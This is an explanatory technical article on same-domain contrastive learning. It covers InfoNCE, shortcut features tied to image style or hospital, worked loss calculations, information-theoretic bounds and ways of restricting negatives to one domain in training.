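# Same-domain contrastive learning as a way to reduce spurious correlations in representations

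## What are contrastive learning, domains and shortcuts?

Same-domain contrastive learning is a way of training neural networks on data from several sources, such as photographs mixed with sketches, or scans from different hospitals. Contrastive learning is a family of methods in which a network learns by telling a matching example from non-matching ones. The same-domain variant changes which examples the network has to tell apart, to stop it from relying on features that identify the source but are unrelated to what an image shows, such as the texture of a photo or the stain a laboratory uses.

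### Learning by comparison

The network is an encoder, a function that turns an input, such as an image, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to inputs that are alike in ways that matter for later tasks. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which researchers first train the encoder on plentiful unlabelled data, then use whatever labels they have to adjust it or to fit a small classifier on its embeddings.

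Without labels, the training signal has to come from the data. For example, a program cuts two random crops from a photo of a dog, resizes both, and may also shift their colours or blur them. Each random alteration is called an augmentation. One crop is the anchor, the example being compared, and the other is the positive, which the anchor should match. Crops of other images are negatives, which the anchor should not match. Training adjusts the encoder so that the anchor's embedding moves towards the positive's and away from those of the negatives.

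Methods differ in where they get their negatives. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which takes them from the rest of the batch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step. With a batch of 8,192 images, each augmented twice, every anchor has one positive and 16,382 negatives. MoCo, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), keeps the embeddings of recent batches in a queue and reuses them as negatives, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the batch size. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) uses class labels, so every other example of the anchor's class in the batch becomes a positive and only examples of other classes remain as negatives.

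In a dataset that mixes photos and sketches, a method that uses labels treats a photo of a dog and a sketch of a different dog as a match. SimCLR and MoCo, which don't use labels, treat that pair as a mismatch, as they do two photos of different dogs. Khosla and colleagues point out that methods without labels rely on such false negatives being rare. SimCLR is several years old, but *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) takes it as its main example because so many later algorithms build on it.

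### The InfoNCE loss

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. The standard one here is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) defined as the cross-entropy of picking the one positive out of a set of samples. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, so the loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. For one anchor with one positive and $K$ negatives the formula is

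$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,\,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,\,p)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s(a,\,n_k)/\tau}}$$

Here $a$, $p$ and $n_1$ to $n_K$ are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negatives. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions to 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The researcher chooses the temperature $\tau$, a positive number that divides every similarity. The logarithm is natural. He and colleagues interpret the expression as a classifier with $K+1$ options, one of which is correct.

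In this example, the anchor is a crop of a dog photo, there are three negatives, and the temperature is 0.5. The similarities below are invented.

| Compared with the anchor | Similarity | Divided by 0.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second crop of the same dog photo (positive) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 |
| Photo of an elephant | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| Sketch of a dog | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 |
| Sketch of an elephant | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

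The exponentials add up to 10.16. The positive's share is 4.95 / 10.16, or 0.49, and the loss is −log 0.49, about 0.72. If the encoder gave all four candidates the same similarity, the positive's share would be one quarter and the loss would be 1.39.

The temperature controls how much each negative counts. At 0.5, the elephant photo, the negative most similar to the anchor, makes up 64% of the negatives' total. At 0.1 it makes up more than 99%, so the two sketches hardly matter. A small temperature therefore concentrates training on the hardest negatives, those the encoder comes closest to confusing with the positive.

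### Domains, style and shortcuts

A domain is a source or condition of data collection, such as an image style, a hospital, a speaker or a dataset. In the table, photos are one domain and sketches another. Style means the features that come with the domain and do not determine the class, such as colour, texture, recording noise or a sketch's pencil lines on white paper. Content means the features that determine what the example shows or says, such as an elephant's trunk and large ears.

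The encoder could lower the loss of 0.72 by learning to tell dogs from elephants, which would push the elephant photo away. It could also lower the loss by learning to detect pencil lines on white paper. Nearly every sketch has them and hardly any photo does, so the encoder can use this feature alone to reject both sketches as matches for the dog photo, whatever animal they show. If the sketches' similarity to the anchor falls to −1, their exponentials shrink to 0.14 each, the total drops to 8.54, and the loss falls to 0.55. The encoder has then improved at its training task without getting better at telling a dog from an elephant.

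*Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2021) describes this problem for contrastive learning on mixed domains. When negatives come from various domains, the encoder uses both category and domain features to push them away. Augmentation does not prevent this, because cropping, blurring and recolouring cannot turn a sketch of a dog into a photo.

Where an augmentation exists for the feature, it can help a good deal. Chen and colleagues noticed that crops of one photo tend to share a distribution of colours, and that a histogram of those colours is enough to tell images apart. They conjectured that networks exploit this instead of learning what the images contain. When they increased random colour distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the encoder's output rose from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a large collection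 of labelled photos. The same change lowered the accuracy of networks trained directly on the labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so the benefit seems specific to the contrastive task. They also found that with a single type of augmentation the encoder could identify the positive almost perfectly and still produce poor embeddings, so a low contrastive loss is weak evidence that an encoder has learned anything useful.

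Colour histograms and pencil lines are both shortcuts, meaning features that lower the training loss but stop working when the data change. A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, an association that holds in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term and collects many examples. In one, a classifier recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. In another, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make a reasonable guess about whether the patient had the disease.

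Such a model looks accurate in testing because the test set is usually a random part of the same collection as the training data, so the spurious correlation holds there too. For example, a collection might have equal numbers of dogs and elephants, with 90% of the dogs shown in photos and 90% of the elephants in sketches. A classifier that calls every photo a dog and every sketch an elephant scores 90% on held-out images from this collection. On a new collection of photos, half of them of elephants, it scores 50%, no better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule only if its data differ systematically from the training set.

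Recent work shows that the embeddings of pathology foundation models, which are large encoders trained once for use in many tasks, still carry a great deal of domain information. The inputs are images of stained tissue, and the domains are the medical centres they come from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in embedding space. Only one model, Virchow2, had neighbourhoods where cancer type mattered more than medical centre, and the embeddings as a whole clustered more strongly by centre than by tissue or cancer type. The PathoROB benchmark extends this kind of measurement to 28 biological classes and 34 centres, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses it on ten models.

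*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that no model it tested was consistently robust. Among four models that encode whole slides, some represented mostly biology and others mostly the confounding conditions. These encoders were trained in different ways, so the results cannot be attributed to InfoNCE, but they do show that large modern encoders still represent domain information.

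### Testing on an unseen domain

Domain generalization means training a model on several domains so that it performs well on a domain absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes it from domain adaptation, where the learner may use unlabelled examples from the test domain. In domain generalization the learner has no such examples, so it has to assume that something that holds across the training domains will also hold in the new one. This assumption is easy to accept for dogs and elephants, because an elephant has a trunk in every style.

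*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, an image collection often used in this field and named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Li and colleagues wanted larger differences between domains than earlier photo-only benchmarks offered. They measured an average accuracy drop of 20.2% when moving from a familiar style to an unseen one, twice the drop on VLCS, a benchmark made of four photo collections.

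DomainNet is much larger, with about 0.6 million images in 345 classes and six styles: clipart, infographics, paintings, real photos, sketches, and quick drawings by players of an online game. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) built it for *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They took the quick drawings from the game's data. For the other five styles, they entered a class name together with a style name into image search engines, and annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results. Every image in both collections has a domain label and a class label. Domain labels are often easier to get, since a hospital knows which scans are its own long before a doctor has labelled them. This is part of the appeal of methods that need only domain labels.

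The standard test leaves one or more domains out of training and measures accuracy on them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the simplest case, which is to train on the photos, paintings and cartoons of PACS and test on its sketches. Researchers usually repeat this with each style left out in turn. Accuracy can differ widely by style, which an average hides. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary classifier, trained each time on the other three styles pooled together, averaged 85.7%, but it reached 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. On DomainNet, Zhang and colleagues left out three domains at once, training on paintings, real photos and sketches and testing on clipart, infographics and quick drawings.

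An encoder outputs embeddings, not class names, so researchers can test it by training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the embeddings while keeping the encoder frozen. The probe's accuracy measures how easily the class can be read from the embedding. Because the probe is so simple, a high score is mostly due to the encoder.

A domain probe works the same way but predicts the domain. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, used one on handwritten digits that were mostly red in one training domain and mostly blue in the other. After standard contrastive learning, the probe was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the embeddings still held some information about the domain. A score near chance would mean that the probe found little of this information, though a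 more flexible classifier might find more. It also wouldn't show whether the embeddings kept the content, since any domain probe would score at chance if the encoder returned the same embedding for every image.

Most contrastive methods draw negatives from all domains together, which this report calls pooled contrast. Same-domain contrast draws them only from the anchor's domain. The encoder has to tell a dog photo from other photos, and a dog sketch from other sketches, so whether an image is a photo or a sketch no longer helps it tell them apart. The strict form also draws positives only from the anchor's domain, which matters mainly when class labels determine the positives.

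## Why do same-domain comparisons remove the reward for style?

InfoNCE depends on differences in similarity, so a feature lowers the loss only if it makes a negative less similar to the anchor than the positive is. With a single negative, the formula simplifies to

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{(s(a,\,n) - s(a,\,p))/\tau}\right)$$

Suppose an encoder detects style, and this adds a fixed amount to the similarity of any two examples from the same domain. The effect on the loss then depends on which domains the positive and negative come from.

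| Positive comes from | Negative comes from | Effect of detecting style |
|---|---|---|
| The anchor's domain | The anchor's domain | None, because both become more similar to the anchor by the same amount |
| The anchor's domain | Another domain | Lowers the loss, because only the positive becomes more similar |
| Another domain | The anchor's domain | Raises the loss, because only the negative becomes more similar |
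| Another domain | The same other domain as the positive | None, because neither becomes more similar |

Suppose the anchor is a photo of a dog and the positive is a second crop of that photo. If the negative is a sketch, the encoder can lower the loss by detecting pencil lines. If the negative is another photo, shared style adds the same similarity to both candidates and cancels in the exponent, so the encoder has to separate them by other features. If the positive is instead a dog sketch and the negative is an elephant photo, encoding style raises the loss, because it makes the anchor more similar to the negative. Replacing the elephant photo with an elephant sketch makes style cancel again.

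On pooled data, SimCLR and MoCo mix the first two rows of the table, because their positives always come from the anchor's own image. Same-domain contrast keeps only the first row, and Zhang and colleagues base their method on this cancellation. Tsai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel*, apply the same reasoning to sensitive attributes such as gender. If every example in a comparison has the same gender, a model can't use gender to tell the positive from the negatives. They also make the stronger claim that the model will then ignore the attribute, which the loss alone does not guarantee.

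Researchers use the opposite arrangement when they want an encoder to record an attribute. In the weakly supervised methods that Tsai, Li and colleagues describe, the positive is a random example that shares an attribute with the anchor, and the negatives come from the whole dataset. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) uses such an arrangement for robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. It trains a separate encoder to recognise domain conditions. Each training item takes two different video clips and applies four transformations to both, one at a time, which gives four positive pairs. The negatives include the same two clips under the other transformations. The encoder can't tell the positive from these negatives by what happens in the clips, so it has to learn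 the domain condition.

The cancellation in the first row of the table is exact only for features that are the same throughout a domain. Photos also differ from each other in colour and lighting, and an encoder can still use those differences to tell them apart. Same-domain contrast does not prevent these shortcuts, so researchers still need augmentation.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows when style pays and by how much. It is an illustration with an artificial encoder and invented numbers. The encoder gives a share $\alpha$ of its embedding to style and the remaining $1-\alpha$ to content, so the similarity of two examples is

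$$s = (1-\alpha)\,[\text{same content}] + \alpha\,[\text{same style}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the two examples match in that respect and 0 otherwise. The positive matches the anchor in both respects, so its similarity is always 1. The temperature is 0.5, and a fifth of the 20 negatives share the anchor's content.

In the pooled case, the anchor is a dog photo and half the negatives are sketches. Each negative contributes $e^{(s-1)/0.5}$ to a total, and the loss is the logarithm of 1 plus that total.

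| Negatives | Number | Similarity | Contribution at α = 0 | Contribution at α = 0.153 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of other dogs | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Photos of other things | 8 | α | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Sketches of dogs | 2 | 1 − α | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Sketches of other things | 8 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

An encoder that ignores style has $\alpha = 0$ and a loss of 1.969. Raising $\alpha$ makes the dog sketches less similar to the anchor, which lowers the loss, but it also makes the photos of other things more similar, which raises it. The loss is lowest where these two contributions are equal:

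$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.5}{2}\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx 0.153$$

At this value the loss is 1.950. The best encoder for the pooled task therefore gives about 15% of its embedding to style.

In the same-domain case, all 20 negatives are photos, four of dogs and 16 of other things. At $\alpha = 0$ the loss is again 1.969, because an encoder that ignores style treats a photo and a sketch alike. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.153 now increases the contribution of the 16 photos of other things from 2.17 to 2.94 and reduces no other contribution. The loss therefore rises to 2.072, and it is lowest at $\alpha = 0$.

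Style helps in the pooled case only because content alone does not separate every negative. Two of the sketches show dogs, so they are false negatives, and this encoder can push them away only by using style. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) calls this problem class collision. If no negative showed a dog, content alone would give every sketch a similarity of 0, and the best $\alpha$ would be 0 in the pooled case too.

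The same calculation works for other mixtures. If a fraction $p$ of the negatives share the anchor's content, and a fraction $q$ come from other domains, the best share is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau}{2}\ln\frac{p\,q}{(1-p)(1-q)}$$

or 0 where this expression is negative. Adding domains increases the reward for style. With four equally common domains instead of two, three quarters of the pooled negatives come from elsewhere, the best share rises to 0.428, and the loss falls to 1.820.

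Adding classes reduces the reward for style, because fewer negatives then share the anchor's content. With two equal domains and a temperature of 0.5, using style stops lowering the loss once fewer than about 12% of the negatives share that content. This threshold depends heavily on the temperature, because the hardest negatives count for more when the temperature is low, and for an encoder that relies on content, the dog sketches are among the hardest. At a temperature of 0.1, the threshold falls to about one negative in 22,000, so even with 345 equally common classes, as many as DomainNet has, the best share for style is still 0.21.

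### Features that are easy to learn

The artificial encoder encodes content and style equally well from the start, but a real network can't. Early in training, a real network has learned very little about content, so it can use content to separate few of the negatives, whatever they depict. It may already be able to detect colour or texture, and on pooled data it can use them to lower the loss immediately.

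In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) modelled an image as a set of independent features and considered the limit of infinitely many negatives. They proved that, for any one feature, some encoders that discard it reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, as do some that keep it. A network that relies on style at the expense of content may therefore still minimise the loss. The loss doesn't determine which features a network uses when several would do, so the choice may depend on which are easier to learn.

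In their main experiment, they trained 33 encoders with SimCLR on artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. They left out the colour augmentations to avoid damaging the colour feature. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, and shape and texture worse. Colour is easy in the sense that a linear classifier can read it well even from a network with random weights. For a second dataset, they pasted copies of a handwritten digit over photos of objects. When the contrastive task was too easy, a linear classifier recognised the objects less accurately after training than before.

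Robinson and colleagues made the task harder, either by lowering the temperature or by using negatives that the encoder represented as more similar to the anchor. Both changes improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. In the worked example, a low temperature favours style instead. The two results are consistent because a lower temperature gives more weight to the negatives that the encoder's current features don't distinguish from the anchor. If the encoder relies on colour, those negatives share the anchor's colour, and shape or texture helps to tell them apart from it. If the encoder relies on content, they share the anchor's content, and on pooled data style helps.

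Same-domain contrast also makes the task harder, but only for encoders that rely on domain information. Lewis and colleagues use a graded version that keeps negatives from all domains but gives a lower temperature, and hence more weight, to those more likely to come from the anchor's domain. As domain information disappears from the embeddings, these probabilities become more similar, and the method approaches the ordinary loss with a single temperature.

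### The argument in terms of shared information

Information theory gives a more general version of the argument, which doesn't depend on how an encoder divides its embedding. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Here $X$ and $Y$ are the embeddings of two matching views, such as two crops of one photo. Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, treat InfoNCE as a quantity to maximise. In terms of the loss, their definition amounts to

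$$\text{InfoNCE} = \log n - \inf_f \, \mathbb{E}\,[\ell_f] \;\le\; I(X;Y)$$

Here $n$ is the number of candidates, including the positive. The function $f(x,y)$ scores a pair of embeddings. A common choice is cosine similarity divided by the temperature, computed after a small extra network has processed both embeddings. The term $\ell_f$ is the loss for one anchor with these scores in place of $s/\tau$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and "inf" is the lowest value any scoring function can reach. Training that lowers the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

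Conditional InfoNCE picks one value $z$ of a variable $Z$, such as one domain or one speaker, and takes all $n$ pairs from it:

$$\text{C-InfoNCE} = \log n - \inf_f \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ell_f \mid Z = z] \;\le\; I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The bound on the right is the conditional mutual information, which is the mutual information within each domain, averaged over the domains. The scoring function is now $f(x,y,z)$, and the extra input makes it more expensive to compute. Weak-Conditional InfoNCE still takes all pairs from one domain but scores them with $f(x,y)$, as ordinary InfoNCE does. It is the same-domain contrast of the worked example, in which only the choice of negatives changes. Its bounds are

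$$\text{WeaC-InfoNCE} \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{X,Y} \,\|\, \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[P_{X|Z}P_{Y|Z}\right]\right) \le I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

The middle term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares matching pairs with random pairs from a common domain. Tsai, Ma and colleagues call it the weak-conditional mutual information. It can't exceed the conditional mutual information, because a scoring function that takes $z$ as an input doesn't have to use it. If $x$ determines the domain, a function of $x$ and $y$ can compute $z$, so the two quantities are equal.

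The difference between pooled and same-domain contrast is easiest to see when each view alone determines the domain, as a crop of a sketch nearly always does. The information that $X$ carries about $Y$ and $Z$ together can be split in two ways:

$$I(X;\,Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

Since $Y$ determines the domain, $X$ can add nothing about $Z$ once $Y$ is known, and $I(X;Z \mid Y)$ is zero. Since $X$ determines the domain as well, $I(X;Z)$ equals $H(Z)$, the entropy of the domain, which is the total uncertainty about where an example comes from. It follows that

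$$I(X;Y) = H(Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

Pooled contrast rewards an encoder for distinguishing examples within a domain and adds up to $H(Z)$, the entropy of the domain label, for encoding the domain. With four equally common domains, $H(Z)$ is log 4, or 1.39. Same-domain contrast offers only the within-domain reward. In pooled training, an encoder that removes all trace of the domain from its embeddings loses the reward for encoding it.

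The reward for encoding style can be large when there are many domains. Tsai, Ma and colleagues used speech from 251 speakers, with 128 negatives per anchor. If the speakers were equally common and the negatives were drawn at random from all of them, about 60% of anchors would have no negative from their own speaker. An encoder that scored all 129 candidates equally would have a loss of log 129, or 4.86. An encoder that learned only to recognise the speaker, and did so perfectly, could reduce the loss to about 0.32 on average if its scores could separate same-speaker from other-speaker pairs widely enough. With same-speaker negatives, its loss would stay at 4.86.

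The conditional objective doesn't penalize domain information in the embeddings. Attaching a copy of the domain label to every embedding would leave $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ unchanged. In the worked example, style raised the same-domain loss only because it took up space that content could have used, so an encoder with spare space can keep style without raising the loss. The small extra network between the embedding and the similarity can also discard the domain before the loss is computed, while the embedding keeps it.

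Tsai, Ma and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. To remove age or gender from the embeddings, they combined the conditional objective with an explicit limit of 0.1 on the mutual information between the embeddings and the attribute. Their speech experiment used conditioning alone, and a linear classifier could still identify the speaker in about 71% of cases.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

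Same-domain contrast also leaves open how the embeddings of different domains relate to each other. Its loss contains only similarities between examples from the same domain. Rotating a set of embeddings leaves all the angles between them unchanged, so for any rotation $R$,

$$(Rx)\cdot(Ry) = x \cdot y$$

Rotating the embeddings of all sketches, while leaving the photos in place, therefore changes no term in the loss.

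For example, an encoder with two-dimensional embeddings might place dogs at 0° and elephants at 90° in both photos and sketches. If the embeddings of all sketches rotate by 90°, sketched dogs move to 90° and sketched elephants to 180°. Dogs and elephants are still as far apart within each domain, so the loss stays the same. But a classifier trained on the photos would classify every sketched dog as an elephant.

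Ordinary InfoNCE has a similar but harmless freedom. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, a theoretical paper from 2021, showed that under certain assumptions an encoder that minimises the loss recovers the underlying features of the data up to a single rotation or reflection of the whole space. A linear classifier trained on the rotated embeddings works just as well, because its weights can be rotated to match. Same-domain contrast allows a separate rotation for each domain, and a single linear classifier cannot undo several different rotations.

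Pooled contrast without labels doesn't align the domains either. Every pair of images from different domains is a negative pair, so the loss pushes a dog photo away from a dog sketch as well as from an elephant sketch. Same-domain contrast removes this push but doesn't pull the dog photo and dog sketch together.

A second result by Robinson and colleagues is that if the positive and all negatives always share certain features with the anchor, every encoder that reaches the ideal minimum of the loss suppresses those features. This means that the embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the features take. If the shared feature is the domain, photos and sketches would each cover the whole embedding space evenly. A domain probe would then score at chance, because any point in the space would be equally likely to represent a photo or a sketch.

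This result doesn't rule out the problem with rotations, because an evenly covered sphere is still evenly covered after a rotation. Sketched dogs could still end up where photographed elephants are. The proof builds an ideal encoder by joining separate encoders, one for each value of the shared features, and doesn't require them to be aligned with each other. So even a domain probe that performs at chance doesn't show that the classes line up across domains. With limited data and imperfect training, the domains may also remain in separate regions, where a probe can easily tell them apart.

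Robinson and colleagues' analysis of the ideal minimum assumes that an encoder can give both views of an example exactly the same embedding. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, instead divide the underlying features into a part $u$, which a positive pair shares, and a part $v$, which varies within the pair and which a faithful encoder should also represent. They prove that with negatives from the whole dataset, an encoder can always lower the loss by shrinking $v$ a little relative to $u$. This makes positives more similar, and if the change is small enough, it adds a negligible amount to the loss from the negatives. If domain is part of $u$, pooled contrast gives it more weight than a faithful representation would.

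They correct the loss by drawing negatives that share $u$ with the anchor. Under these assumptions, faithful encoders then reach the minimum, including ones from which $u$ is still perfectly readable. They also prove that the minimum is not unique, because any rearrangement of the underlying features that preserves their overall distribution and the probabilities of positive pairs gives the same loss. One such rearrangement is to rotate $v$ by a different amount for each value of $u$, which corresponds to rotating each domain separately.

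Same-domain contrast applies only part of this correction. In training without labels, two crops of a photo share domain and content, so $u$ includes both. Same-domain negatives share the anchor's domain but usually differ in content, so they remove the extra weight on domain and keep the extra weight on content, which a later classifier needs.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested the full correction on artificial data with three underlying coordinates, one of which they kept the same within every positive pair. They generated the data in five ways and measured how much of the variation in the true coordinates a linear function of the embeddings could explain, with 1 being perfect. In four of the five cases, a general-purpose network trained with ordinary InfoNCE scored between 0.05 and 0.25, and corrected negatives raised this to between 0.60 and 0.65. In the fifth, ordinary InfoNCE averaged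 0.72, with large differences between runs, and the correction gave 0.62. Encoders whose structure matched the way the data were generated scored at least 0.88 even with ordinary InfoNCE, but the researchers could build one for only four of the five cases.

The last figure suggests why same-domain contrast may work better in practice than the rotation argument implies. To rotate sketches differently from photos, a network has to distinguish the two internally. A network that applies the same edge and shape detectors to both may produce similar features for a photographed trunk and a sketched one, even though no term in the loss requires it. But this depends on the architecture and on how visually similar the domains are. Some methods therefore add positives from other domains, or another way of matching examples across domains, to align the domains directly.

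## How is the restriction built into training?

If every training example has a domain label, researchers can keep negatives within the anchor's domain by filling each batch from a single domain, deleting the cross-domain comparisons from a mixed batch, or keeping a separate store of negatives for each domain. These methods differ in how many negatives each anchor gets, and single-domain batches also affect other parts of the network. If domain labels are missing, or too few examples share a label, researchers have to approximate the restriction.

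### Batches, masks and queues

Single-domain batches require no change to the loss. At each step the program picks a domain, draws the whole batch from it and applies SimCLR as usual. Every image appears equally often if the program picks domains in proportion to their size. If it instead picks among four domains with equal probability and one holds 5% of the data, its images appear five times as often as they would under proportional sampling. Each update depends on only one domain, so an update on sketches may undo some of what the encoder learned from photos. Averaging the gradients of several single-domain batches before each update avoids this but requires more computation per update.

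A mask can apply the restriction to an ordinary batch that mixes domains. The program computes the similarity of every pair of crops, then replaces it with minus infinity if the two crops come from different domains. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so these pairs contribute nothing to the loss.

```
repeat:
    images, domain = a mixed batch of N images with domain labels
    crops = two random augmentations of each image        # 2N crops
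    z = encoder(crops), with each embedding scaled to length 1
    S = (z · zᵀ) / temperature                            # 2N × 2N table
    for every pair (i, j):
        if i = j or domain[i] ≠ domain[j]:
            S[i, j] = −∞
    loss = average over i of
           log(sum over j of exp(S[i, j])) − S[i, partner(i)]
    update the encoder to lower the loss
```

`partner(i)` is the other crop of the same image. Both crops keep the image's domain label, so the mask never deletes a positive. Without the domain condition, the code is ordinary SimCLR. If an image is the only one from its domain in the batch, its two crops have no negatives left, so their loss is zero and the encoder learns nothing from them in that step.

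The third way replaces MoCo's single queue of recent embeddings with one queue per domain and compares each anchor only with negatives from its own domain's queue. *Towards Domain-Invariant Self-Supervised Learning with Batch Styles Standardization* (Scalbert, Vakalopoulou and Couzinié-Devy, 2023) describes two methods of this type, DARLING and BrAD. The next section covers the loss used in DARLING, which is Zhang and colleagues' method. BrAD's queues hold embeddings from a momentum encoder, a copy of the main encoder that changes slowly enough for embeddings from earlier steps to remain roughly comparable with new ones.

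With queues of fixed length, a rare domain has as many negatives as a common one, but they are older. Suppose each queue holds 4,096 embeddings and each mixed batch of 1,024 images adds one embedding per image. A domain with a quarter of the data replaces its whole queue every 16 steps, while a domain with 5% takes 80 steps. A queue can also be too long for its domain. If the domain has only 2,000 images, the queue holds about two embeddings of each, so older crops of the anchor's own image count as negatives.

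Scalbert and colleagues object that domain-specific components like these don't scale to many domains. For queues, the main difficulty is refreshing them. With 251 equally common speakers, as in the speech data of the previous section, 251 queues of 4,096 embeddings with 128 numbers each would take up only about half a gigabyte. But a batch of 1,024 clips would contain about four per speaker, so replacing all the embeddings in a queue would take around 1,000 steps.

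### How many negatives remain?

In SimCLR, a batch of 1,024 images produces 2,048 crops, so each anchor has one positive and 2,046 negatives. If a mask limits the negatives to the anchor's domain and there are four equally common domains, about 256 images in the batch come from that domain. They produce 512 crops, or 510 negatives after excluding the anchor and its positive. A domain with 5% of the data has about 51 images in the batch, which leaves 100 negatives. In about 95% of random batches, that domain would have between 37 and 65 images, or 72 to 128 negatives per anchor.

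| Method, with 1,024 images per batch | Negatives per anchor, four equal domains | Negatives per anchor, domain with 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled contrast | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| Mask on a mixed batch | 510 | About 100 |
| Single-domain batches | 2,046 | 2,046 |
| Queue of 4,096 per domain | 4,096 | 4,096, but older |

With a mask, the batch would need 4,096 images to give every anchor 2,046 negatives if there were four equal domains, and nearly 20,500 for a domain that makes up 5% of the images.

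The mask is less wasteful than these figures make it look, because it keeps all 510 of the negatives that pooled contrast draws from the anchor's domain. It removes the 1,536 comparisons that the encoder could make easier by detecting the domain. Similarly, the InfoNCE bound from the previous section cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 7.62 for 2,047 candidates and 6.24 for 511. The difference of 1.39 equals the reward for encoding four equally common domains under pooled contrast.

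The rare domain is more of a problem because its limit is log 101, or 4.62. Once the encoder can reliably pick the positive out of 101 candidates, anchors from this domain provide little further training signal. Single-domain batches or queues suit data with rare domains better. For a few domains of similar size, a mask is usually the simplest choice because it needs only domain labels and a small change to the loss.

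### What happens to batch normalisation?

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts each feature's batch mean and divides by its batch standard deviation. During training, the layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which replace the batch's own values at test time. Single-domain batches change both the batch statistics and the running averages.

A hypothetical feature averages 2 on photos and 6 on sketches, with a standard deviation of 1 within each domain. In a batch with equal numbers of photos and sketches, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so batch normalization maps the photo average to −0.89 and the sketch average to 0.89. In single-domain batches, the layer subtracts each domain's mean, so both averages become 0. This removes a difference in style before the loss is computed.

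The difference between the domains returns at test time. If training alternates between photo and sketch batches, the running mean settles near 4. The running variance settles near 1 because it averages the variance within batches, which excludes the gap between the two domains. The average photo then becomes −2 and the average sketch becomes 2, although later layers received values centred on 0 throughout training. This mismatch could lower accuracy even if the contrastive loss worked as intended.

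In a network with batch normalisation, switching from pooled to single-domain batches changes both the negatives and the normalisation statistics, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. Comparing pooled contrast with a mask that excludes cross-domain negatives does isolate it, because the encoder processes the same mixed batches in both cases. Layer normalisation, which most vision transformers use, also avoids the problem because it computes its statistics from each example alone.

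### When too few examples match

All three methods need several examples with the same value of the variable that defines the domain. Such examples are easy to find when the variable is one of four image styles, but difficult to find when it is age in years or a combination of many attributes. With a continuous variable, such as the exact colour of a background, two examples may never match.

Tsai, Li and colleagues use every example in the batch and give more weight to those with similar values. In their example of comparing 80-year-olds, a strict method would need other people aged exactly 80, while theirs gives the highest weights to people between 70 and 90. Lewis and colleagues' domain-dependent temperature is also graded, but it depends on estimated domain membership instead of a comparison of known values.

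For a batch of $b$ examples, let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the embeddings of two views of example $i$, and $z_i$ its value of the conditioning variable. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are, and the matrix $K_Z$ contains the kernel for every pair of $z$ values in the batch. The weights come from

$$W = (K_Z + \lambda I)^{-1} K_Z$$

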